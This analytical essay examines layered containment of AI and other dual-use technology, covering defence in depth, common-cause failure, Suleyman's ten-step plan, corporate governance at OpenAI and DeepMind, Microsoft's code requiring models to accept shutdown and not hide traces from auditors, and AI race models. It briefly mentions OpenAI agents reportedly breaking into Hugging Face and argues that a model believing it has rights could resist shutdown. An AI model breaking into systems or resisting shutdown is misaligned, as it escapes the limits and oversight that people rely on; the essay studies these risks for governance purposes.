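# Layered containment of powerful technology under commercial pressure

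## What containment means and why overlapping controls are proposed

Containment of a technology is a society's ability to monitor, limit and, if necessary, stop it at every stage from research to use. Layered containment seeks that ability through several partly independent controls run by different institutions, so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm. A firm tests its own product, an outside auditor examines the firm, a regulator can fine it, and a treaty commits the regulator's government to keep the rules in force. States and industries have built such arrangements around nuclear exports, chemical weapons, aircraft and synthetic DNA, and proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same pattern. However, the firms that sell these technologies often earn more, at least in the short run, when the controls are loose. Whether overlapping controls can withstand this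 commercial pressure depends a good deal on whether they fail one at a time or all at once.

### Containing a technology and containing an AI system

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made containment central to his book *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage of development or deployment. He argues that inventors lose control of an invention soon after they release it. Alfred Nobel, for example, meant his explosives only for mining and railway construction. Suleyman also argues that the need for containment grows with capability, because more powerful technologies reach deeper into ordinary life.

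In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal guardrails at different levels, rather than a sealed box, except perhaps for things like rogue malware or pathogens. He thinks regulation is essential but insufficient, because regulators write rules only for what they can anticipate, and rules do not stop accidents or determined bad actors or give firms an incentive to replace the money at stake. He concedes that containment looks impossible given the incentives, but insists that it must be possible. This expresses a need for containment but leaves open whether any set of mechanisms would work, including the ten steps he went on to propose.

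Suleyman has also used "containment" in a narrower sense. In a post on X on 7 January 2026, covered in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026), he complained that people in AI conflate containment with alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to reflect human values and act in human interests. Containment, in the post, means setting boundaries on the system, restricting its agency and enforcing those limits. He argued that containment has to come first.

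Containment in the narrow sense does not guarantee containment in the broad sense. A company could contain one AI system perfectly while a rival released a similar system with no limits, and the technology would remain uncontained. Suleyman (2025) came close to this point two months earlier in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He asks how anyone will "contain (secure and control)" a system that keeps getting smarter, and adds that every commercial lab, start-up and government would have to manage it, all the time. The obstacle he names is that developers of less safe systems may move faster. That makes restraint a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all showed restraint, but each gains by not doing so. The broad sense of containment applies to reactors and nerve agents as much as to AI, and limits on a single AI system are one technical safeguard within it.

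### Dual use and the kinds of layer

Most technologies that people want to contain are dual-use, meaning they have valuable civilian uses as well as the capacity for serious harm. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a laboratory that orders synthetic DNA for vaccine research could order the DNA of a dangerous virus. A total ban would lose the benefits, so controls have to separate legitimate users from dangerous ones, which requires information about what buyers do. Suleyman calls general-purpose technologies "omni-use" and argues that the more uses a technology has, the harder it is to contain. He also argues that falling prices and a large strategic advantage make containment harder, while scarce materials and specialised machines make it easier for a time.

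Seven kinds of control recur in attempts to manage such technologies. Technical safeguards are built into the product or the plant, such as an automatic shutdown or a filter on dangerous requests. Company governance covers the board, the safety staff and the internal rules on when to stop. Industry bodies set standards for their members and sometimes inspect them, while auditors examine a firm from outside and report whether its controls work. National law adds licences and penalties, and treaties bind governments to one another. Professional culture, the hardest to write down, is what engineers or scientists will refuse to do even when nobody is checking. Suleyman's proposals cover much of this range, according to a review in Joint Force Quarterly (2025). They include regulation, better technical safety, new models of governance and ownership, and new forms of accountability.

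### Defence in depth and Reason's model

Nuclear engineers call the layering of imperfect protections defence in depth. In a 2024 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publication, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, an expert group that advises the agency restated the principle that a plant should have "consecutive and independent levels of protection", all of which would have to fail before people or the environment were harmed. The levels are meant to catch organisational and behavioural failures as well as broken equipment. After more than 25 years of experience with the concept, the group still saw a need to make the levels more independent of one another.

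The same group had already extended the idea from machinery to institutions. In the IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, the layers are the industry, the regulator and the stakeholders, who include government and special interest groups. In an IAEA news item, Mike Weightman, a member of the group, cited the Fukushima Daiichi accident as evidence that robust national systems of this kind are needed. This approach is close to layered containment as Suleyman describes it, but it aims to prevent accidents at licensed plants, not to control the spread of a technology.

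The familiar image of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese, except that their holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely causes harm. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. In the simplest version of the model, which is the one that matters for counting layers, harm requires a gap in every layer at once.

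Reason attributes the holes to a mixture of active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in earlier, often without noticing, such as understaffing, time pressure, unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years. The model grew quite directly out of nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons* that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison to cheese.

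### What independence is worth

The attraction of layers is arithmetical. Suppose that four controls each stop 90% of the failures that reach them, and that each works or fails regardless of the others. The chance that a failure gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, although no single control is better than mediocre. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, push the same sum further. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten leave one chance in ten billion of a joint failure if they are independent. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the techniques have added nothing.

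Real controls usually fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose that in 5% of cases a shared pressure disables all four controls, and that in the other 95% they work independently as before. Then the share that gets through is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501.

About 5% of failures now reach the public, some 500 times as many as if the controls failed independently. This is a common-cause failure, in which several controls fail at once because the same pressure or error acts on all of them. It accounts for almost the entire total, so adding a fifth control that is open to the same pressure lowers the total only from 5.01% to 5.00%, while adding an equally effective control that the pressure can't affect lowers it to 0.5%.

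Testing each control separately would not reveal the problem either. If the four controls did somewhat better in ordinary cases, so that each still stopped 90% overall, about 5% of cases would still get past all of them. An inspector would record 90% for each control whether the risk of all four failing was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20.

The numbers are invented, but aviation has real cases. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. The crew restarted them and landed safely. According to Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the common cause was an error by the maintenance staff, who had worked on all three engines and left out the seals that stop oil leaks on each one. Engineers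 respond by building backups to different designs. Experiments Downer cites show that this helps, though less than full independence would. He also warns that designers from similar professional cultures tend to converge on similar designs. The same worry applies to institutions, since an auditor, a regulator and a safety manager who trained together may well overlook the same thing.

### Commercial pressure as a common cause

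*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes Reason's metaphor as one in which the holes, or weaknesses in controls, open and close at random. This picture directs attention to chance and away from deliberate action. Commercial pressure, unlike a natural hazard such as volcanic ash, can lead people to weaken controls on purpose, because a firm that earns more when a control is weak has a reason to weaken it and keep it weak.

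The same revenue can also influence every layer. Inside the firm, sales targets compete with safety work for staff and time. An industry body relies on its members' fees, and an auditor may depend on income from the client it examines. Large employers lobby legislators. Governments may hesitate to enforce a treaty against their own leading companies, and Suleyman observes that every nation wants to be at the technological frontier while also trying to control what happens there. Larouzee and Le Coze record Reason's hypothesis that people higher in a hierarchy have greater potential to create latent weaknesses, which is a further concern because commercial targets generally come from the top.

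NASA's Space Shuttle program provides some of the better evidence that one pressure can weaken several safeguards. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how NASA came under pressure to justify the Shuttle's cost by flying it more often. The faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing, and contractors with dual loyalties replaced some dedicated staff. Before the Columbia accident, Shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down to a space station launch. NASA was not selling anything, so the case does not show that the pursuit of profit has the same effect.

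Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. The techniques that cost developers little, including the standard method of training a model on human ratings, shared almost all of their failure conditions. Two techniques were unaffected by most of the conditions, but they were expensive. Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to avoid these two for fear of falling behind competitors, which would leave the companies with the layers most likely to fail together. Their analysis is exploratory and rests more on judgement than experiment.

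Commercial pressure may not be a shared cause of failure across layers in every industry. An airline has a commercial reason to prevent crashes because it loses passengers after one, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one over an unfavorable report. The effect of commercial pressure has to be checked for each layer, because it can differ between two layers of the same system.

### The case against adding layers

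The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more safeguards were the answer, even without commercial pressure. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that extra precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, especially in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and whose failures spread quickly. Dulac and colleagues retell one of his examples, the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also held that redundancy breeds complacency, because people take more risks when they trust the backup.

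Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* extended the argument from equipment to guards at nuclear sites. More guards can mean more shared errors, more shirking as each relies on the others, and more risk-taking by managers who feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. Bunn seems right, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that the argument shows planners must think carefully about numbers but does not show that extra guards bring no benefit.

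High-reliability research gives more reason for hope. Social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied naval aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. According to Reason's summary, staff there expect errors, rehearse failures constantly and hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency. Dulac and colleagues object that peacetime carriers and air traffic control have ample slack, and that safety is nearly their whole purpose. A company that depends on sales has to trade safety against output far more often. The nuclear plants in the sample sell electricity, so they are the more relevant case for layered containment.

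### Four questions for every case

The number of layers is a poor guide to how well they will hold. That depends first on who gains by breaking a control. If nobody does, lapses will be more or less random and Reason's model fits well, but if the seller gains, someone will look for the weak points. It also depends on who can see a breach, since a control that only the firm can observe leaves everyone else relying on the firm's word. Detection is of little use unless somebody can impose a penalty larger than the gain, and is willing to do so when the offender is a major employer or an ally. Finally, it depends on whether the layers fail together, as they might if a boom, a budget cut or a race with a rival weakened the safety team, the auditor and the regulator in the same year.

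## Suleyman's ten-step plan and the objections to it

Mustafa Suleyman and the technology journalist Michael Bhaskar spend most of *The Coming Wave* (2023) explaining why containment is likely to fail, and set out a plan only in the final chapter. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) estimated that the pessimistic part takes up three-quarters of it and found that part more convincing than the plan. The plan would be hard to carry out because it relies on the firms and states whose incentives the rest of the book describes.

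### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman's argument begins with the historical claim that technologies spread by default, because they meet needs, become cheaper and invite imitation. According to the summary of his book in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, attempts to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device) failed in the long run, as did efforts by Tokugawa Japan and Qing China to keep out foreign technology.

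Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology to be harder to hold back than looms were. Both have a vast range of uses and improve quickly, AI systems act with growing autonomy, and a small group can use either to do what once took an army or an industry. The incentives to proceed are also strong, because states want a strategic advantage, firms want profit, and researchers want to publish and to be first. In a 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman told Rob Wiblin that the whole ecosystem "defaults to production".

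The book then argues that if nobody contains these technologies, a few people could cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack. It also argues that if a government tried to prevent this by watching every laboratory and computer, its power over its citizens would create a dystopia. The book therefore rejects both inaction and any single control strong enough to work alone, and proposes a "narrow path" of many partial measures, which societies would have to follow indefinitely. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman compared this effort to the long-range planning of the Cold War, though he did not regard technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

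### The ten steps

The steps run outward from the small number of people who build the technology to the public at large.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Researchers in firms and universities, with public money | Run an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety; spend a legal minimum share of corporate research budgets on safety; build a reliable off switch | Methods that do not yet exist, and firms that will use them when they reduce performance |
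| 2. Audits | Outside auditors and testers | Attack systems in controlled conditions and verify that safeguards work | Access to the systems, and auditors who can afford to report bad news |
| 3. Choke points | Governments, through the few suppliers of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing | Slow development to buy time | Continued scarcity of suppliers, and allies that keep to the same rules |
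| 4. Makers | Engineers, and critics who join them | Build controls in from the start | Employers who listen to them |
| 5. Businesses | Founders, boards and owners | Create companies that tie profit to a social purpose | Owners who accept less control or less profit |
| 6. Governments | National governments | Build technology themselves, license advanced systems, record harms, tax automation | Skilled staff and political support |
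| 7. Alliances | States acting together | Agree on a counterpart to the nuclear treaty, with an international audit authority | The consent of rivals, and a way to verify compliance |
| 8. Culture | Scientists and engineers | Report failures openly and accept precautions | Confidence that an admission will not end a career or help a competitor |
| 9. Movements | The public | Demand controls and hold the other actors to account | Wide understanding and lasting attention |
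| 10. Coherence | No particular institution | Make the other nine reinforce one another | Somebody with enough authority to coordinate them |

Only some of the ten steps are layers in the sense of Reason's model, because only a safeguard, an audit, a chip restriction, a licence or a treaty inspection could stop a dangerous system directly. The other steps mostly make people more willing to operate those controls or pay for them. Several steps also depend on one another. Auditors need a law that gives them access, and the delay that choke points create does little good unless researchers and regulators use it. A loss of political support could therefore weaken the licences, the treaty and the export restrictions at once, which is the common-cause failure that layering is supposed to prevent.

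The plan is also vague about what the law should require. Suleyman was more specific in the interview with Wiblin, where he named three rules he wanted governments to impose on large AI developers. The developers would have to disclose the size of their latest model, prevent their models from coaching people in making weapons, and keep the models out of electioneering. He accepted that people could get around the election rule with freely downloadable models, and hoped only to make the use of AI in electioneering harder and perhaps taboo.

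### Profit and purpose at DeepMind and OpenAI

Suleyman had tried the business step himself. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, but Google never published the names of the board's members. After Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, the founders proposed turning DeepMind into a "global interest company", which *The Coming Wave* describes as having independent trustees in addition to the ordinary board. The talks went on for years, and in May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended them. By then Suleyman had left DeepMind, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

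Google separately announced an external ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested that its members included the president of a conservative think tank.

DeepMind could become independent only if Google agreed, and Google had little to gain by agreeing. It owned the company and was covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. No regulator had a say, so the founders had little to bargain with beyond their willingness to leave. The episode suggests that founders should settle a company's structure before they sell it, but it is weak evidence about new forms of company in general, because Google never let DeepMind try one.

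OpenAI did settle it first. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, but the nonprofit kept control and capped what investors could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not uphold the decision against employees and investors who had a lot of money at stake.

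In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns.

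OpenAI's arrangement survived in a weaker form, while DeepMind's was never set up. The clearest difference is that public officials could block OpenAI's plan. Their intervention preserved the Foundation's formal control, but the Foundation may not use it. At first, nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee, and the events of 2023 showed how hard it is to overrule the people who run a valuable business.

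### Suleyman's position at Microsoft

The renegotiation between OpenAI and Microsoft also changed Suleyman's job. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. With those limits gone, Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

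On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code ranks above the policies of the business that deploys a model, and those policies rank above the user's instructions. Neither businesses nor users can override the code's absolute limits, such as the ban on help with biological or nuclear weapons, or its requirements for human control. A model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, keep to its authorised task, and stop when its authorisation expires. It must not give itself more access or hide traces of its actions from auditors.

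Most of this is containment in the narrow sense, since it limits one company's systems. It is also still a plan. Microsoft had not trained any model on the code when it published the draft, and it aimed to use a revised version from 2027, after a six-week consultation. Microsoft itself would do much of the checking, through safety tests and reviews before and after release. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes a consultation question about how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints, whereas an outside body with no product to sell might have first asked whether to accelerate.

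When he presented the code, Suleyman also called on the leading laboratories to coordinate. In an interview in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, he described the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a "warning shot". He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination means disclosing to responsible third parties how capable a company's models are. Anthropic had just promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. Suleyman listed the remaining obstacles to that idea, including the choice of a neutral third party and the role of regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join the safety pact other companies were then discussing.

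Microsoft has several commercial interests in the rules that Suleyman recommends. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, it positions its own models as an alternative to OpenAI's technology. It also owns a large share of OpenAI. Microsoft's code forbids models to claim consciousness or feelings, and in the same week Suleyman published an essay against Anthropic's practice of training its model Claude to treat its own moral status as uncertain. He claims that this training could make AI impossible to control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. According to Financial Express, he reasons that a system which believes it has rights will be much harder to switch off. This is a plausible claim about how models behave, but Microsoft had no model trained on its own code to compare with Claude.

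Suleyman denied that the industry's warnings were self-interested. One way to judge a company's proposals is by how much they would burden the company itself. A ban on claims of consciousness would burden Microsoft very little, since its products already avoid them. Suleyman also supports disclosure to outsiders and binding regulation, which is harder to attribute to self-interest because both could delay Microsoft's models along with everyone else's. The AI Transparency Initiative, which Microsoft (2026) announced in November, is a mixed case. It would develop open standards for checking any provider's models, with help from more than 40 organisations. The five that Microsoft names (Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars) do not build frontier AI, and Microsoft sells security tools that could use the resulting records.

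In 2023, Wiblin asked Suleyman how he reconciled his calls for caution with the work of his start-up, Inflection, which was then building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman replied that others would build large AI models whether or not he took part, and that a developer has a say in decisions about them. He promised to step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) when necessary.

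Three years later, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft was racing to the frontier and adding AI agents to Windows, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026). His warning and Microsoft's actions are not strictly inconsistent, because an agent in Windows is a long way from a system that redesigns itself. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reports that Suleyman went further on 30 November 2026, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Somebody has to decide when a model has failed to meet this rule, and a developer that decides alone has a commercial reason to keep going.

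### The charge of naivety

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals deeply naive. Their main example is the Apollo program for safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. A moon landing is a daunting engineering problem, but everyone can tell when it has succeeded. Poverty involves many parties who disagree about the goal as well as the means. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety program would face the same disagreements even with full funding.

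The contrast applies to only part of the step. Some safety research has fairly clear tests, such as whether a model accepts shutdown under a wide range of conditions, and more money could help with that research. Persuading competing firms to adopt an expensive method once it exists is much more like reducing poverty.

Their other doubts concern who would carry out the plan. They accept that recent European and American moves to regulate AI resemble the steps on governments and alliances, but they ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development elsewhere. They also note how often Suleyman writes about what "we" must do, when "we" could mean the authors, the AI industry, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no functional "we" exists and proposes to build one.

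That answer mostly restates the problem. The plan can still work if some steps fail, since it is premised on partial measures, and an audit law in one country may do some good without a global treaty. But the tenth step, coherence, requires someone to fit the other nine together, and without a functional "we" it is unclear who that would be.

### Restraint and the concentration of power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports efforts to make restraint of AI possible, but worries that restraint could give too few people too much power. His concern is mainly with restraint between countries. Within one country, a regulator can approve a product without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. Several companies can keep competing, and each can show the regulator its safety evidence without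 revealing its secrets to the others.

That separation is harder to maintain internationally. If the United States wanted approval for a new model from a body that included Chinese staff, the evidence it submitted might contain its most valuable technical secrets, and it would expect them to leak. Governments could respond by sharing everything, but then the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also merge their work into one project or let one dominant country impose the rules on the rest, but either would concentrate control of AI itself.

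Carlsmith also explains why controls on computing hardware may not be enough for long. He uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. If the leading developer stood still, an outsider with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months,

and one with a hundredth in about 53 months. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, although AI that does research could speed it up again. To hold the line for longer, governments would have to monitor research as well as chips. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary". It would also bring the narrow path close to the dystopia that Suleyman wants to avoid.

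In reply to his own objection, he argues that unrestrained development can also concentrate power, in a leading company or state, and that a slower pace would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Designers of an international regime could divide oversight among independent bodies, require transparency and add sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. He still considers the concentration of power a central concern, especially where one country or coalition would enforce restraint through military dominance.

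The objection applies mainly to choke points and alliances, and much less to audits, company structures or professional culture. It is also a reason to prefer that different groups control the layers, even where a single strong authority would be more efficient. Suleyman seems to share the concern, as he told Wiblin that the misuse of centralised power is as bad a threat as the spread of dangerous capabilities.

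### Resilience instead of control

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the emphasis on controlling the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, as the most neglected defence.

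In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of asking a model for a persuasive email. The request can look the same whether the sender plans a marketing campaign or a fraud. An email filter or a bank's security team is better placed to stop the fraud, and can do so whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that efforts to prevent the spread of AI would concentrate it in a few companies and create single points of failure.

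Defences of this kind might hold under commercial pressure when the safeguards inside AI firms fail, because the organisations that maintain them can have a financial reason to do so. A bank that blocks fraud saves its own money, whereas an AI company may lose sales by refusing doubtful requests. But this incentive is sometimes weak. A hospital with a tight budget may put off security work for years, and the people who suffer from a breach are often its patients.

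oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the popularity of the 2025 essay mainly to the fact that people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it does not show that the essay is wrong. A better reply is that societies cannot absorb every kind of harm. They can reverse a fraudulent payment, but not the deaths in a severe pandemic, and nobody knows how to recover from losing control of a system more capable than its operators. Resilience also takes time to build, and a new model may reach the public before hospitals and banks have prepared for it. For harms that are frequent and reversible, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the stronger case. For rare and irreversible ones, controls have to work before the harm occurs, and many of those controls sit inside the companies that are competing to release the next model.

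## Why one firm's restraint is unstable: the race model and Anthropic's pause pledge

A company that wants strict controls may still loosen them because it expects a less careful rival to overtake it. Simple models of technology races help show when that fear is justified. In one real case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, then withdrew the promise in February 2026.

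### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

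Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its level of safety s₁. If the trailing team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is

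(1 − e) × s₁.

To win instead, the trailing team has to lower its own safety to just under s₁ − Δ, and it can then expect a payoff of just under s₁ − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays if

s₁ − Δ > (1 − e) × s₁, which simplifies to s₁ > Δ / e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ / e without tempting the other team to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, because it wants its own AI to succeed. Its safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by enmity:

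s₁ = min(1, Δ / e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The leader takes full precautions only if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

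At enmity 0.5, both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the trailing team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the trailing team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. To guard against this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.4. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards because each fears losing to less careful rivals.

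### The number of rivals and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and the information they have. They draw each team's capability at random from the range 0 to μ, so a high μ means that skill decides the race more than haste does. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
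|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk throughout the table. When all capabilities are known, the risk rises because the leader's average advantage shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

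More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has to choose one level of safety for all races, close or not. This is a problem for proposals that rely on openness about capabilities. It is less of a problem for Suleyman's proposal that companies disclose how capable their models are to responsible third parties, because the danger in the model comes from what rivals learn. The result also doesn't count against openness about precautions, which outsiders need in order to check an agreement.

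Under the same rules, a leader that promises full precautions and keeps its word whatever the others do can make disaster less likely if it has one rival, but more likely if it has several close together. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and enmity 1, the trailing team overtakes with its safety just under 0.8. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20% because the winner has no need to cut further. If a third team is 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other, the winner's safety drops to 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

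### When restraint can hold

The race model has a finish line, and it leaves out customers, regulators and courts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a more general game in which each of two companies either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. In their account, a company should be careful if

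p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that its rival will be careful. The letters a to d are the company's payoffs (so c no longer stands for capability): a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it cuts corners alone, and d if both cut corners.

In a prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. With invented payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the condition becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is false however much a company trusts its rival. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. If a = 4 and c = 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, a company should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If both companies also come to see mutual carelessness as more dangerous,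 so that d falls to 0.5, a probability above one in three is enough.

Askell and colleagues mention the stag hunt only in footnotes, but their main argument supports the same conclusion. They expect companies to cooperate more when they trust each other, gain a lot from shared caution, lose a lot from shared carelessness, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by exploiting a careful rival. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, because a company that cuts corners risks retaliation later. That gives some hope for an industry that releases new models every few months, but Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played only once.

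They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. This is a good reason to want several layers of control. A fine or lawsuit can stop a dangerous product directly and also changes the payoffs so that a company can afford its own internal controls.

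They acknowledge that their analysis has limits. It assumes a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist, since a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. It also treats carefulness as a yes-or-no choice, but in practice companies invest in safety to different degrees. If an agreement is vague, neither side can easily tell when the other has broken it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders had a more optimistic theory about competition, a race to the top in which a firm's safer practice pushes its rivals to match it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how this is supposed to work. The company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its reputation attracts staff whom rivals also want. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they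 turned down why. He reports that after a few of these messages those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The history of published safety policies partly supports him. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Eleven other companies now have one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. These policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

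This is better evidence that companies copy each other's safety policies than that they copy restraint that puts them at a disadvantage. A company can write a safety policy, or copy a published filter for dangerous requests, without falling far behind. In the race model, teams would adopt any precaution that didn't slow them down, but the main drawback of a long pause is the lost speed. Recruits and customers can also reward a company only for what they can see, which favours public documents over internal discipline.

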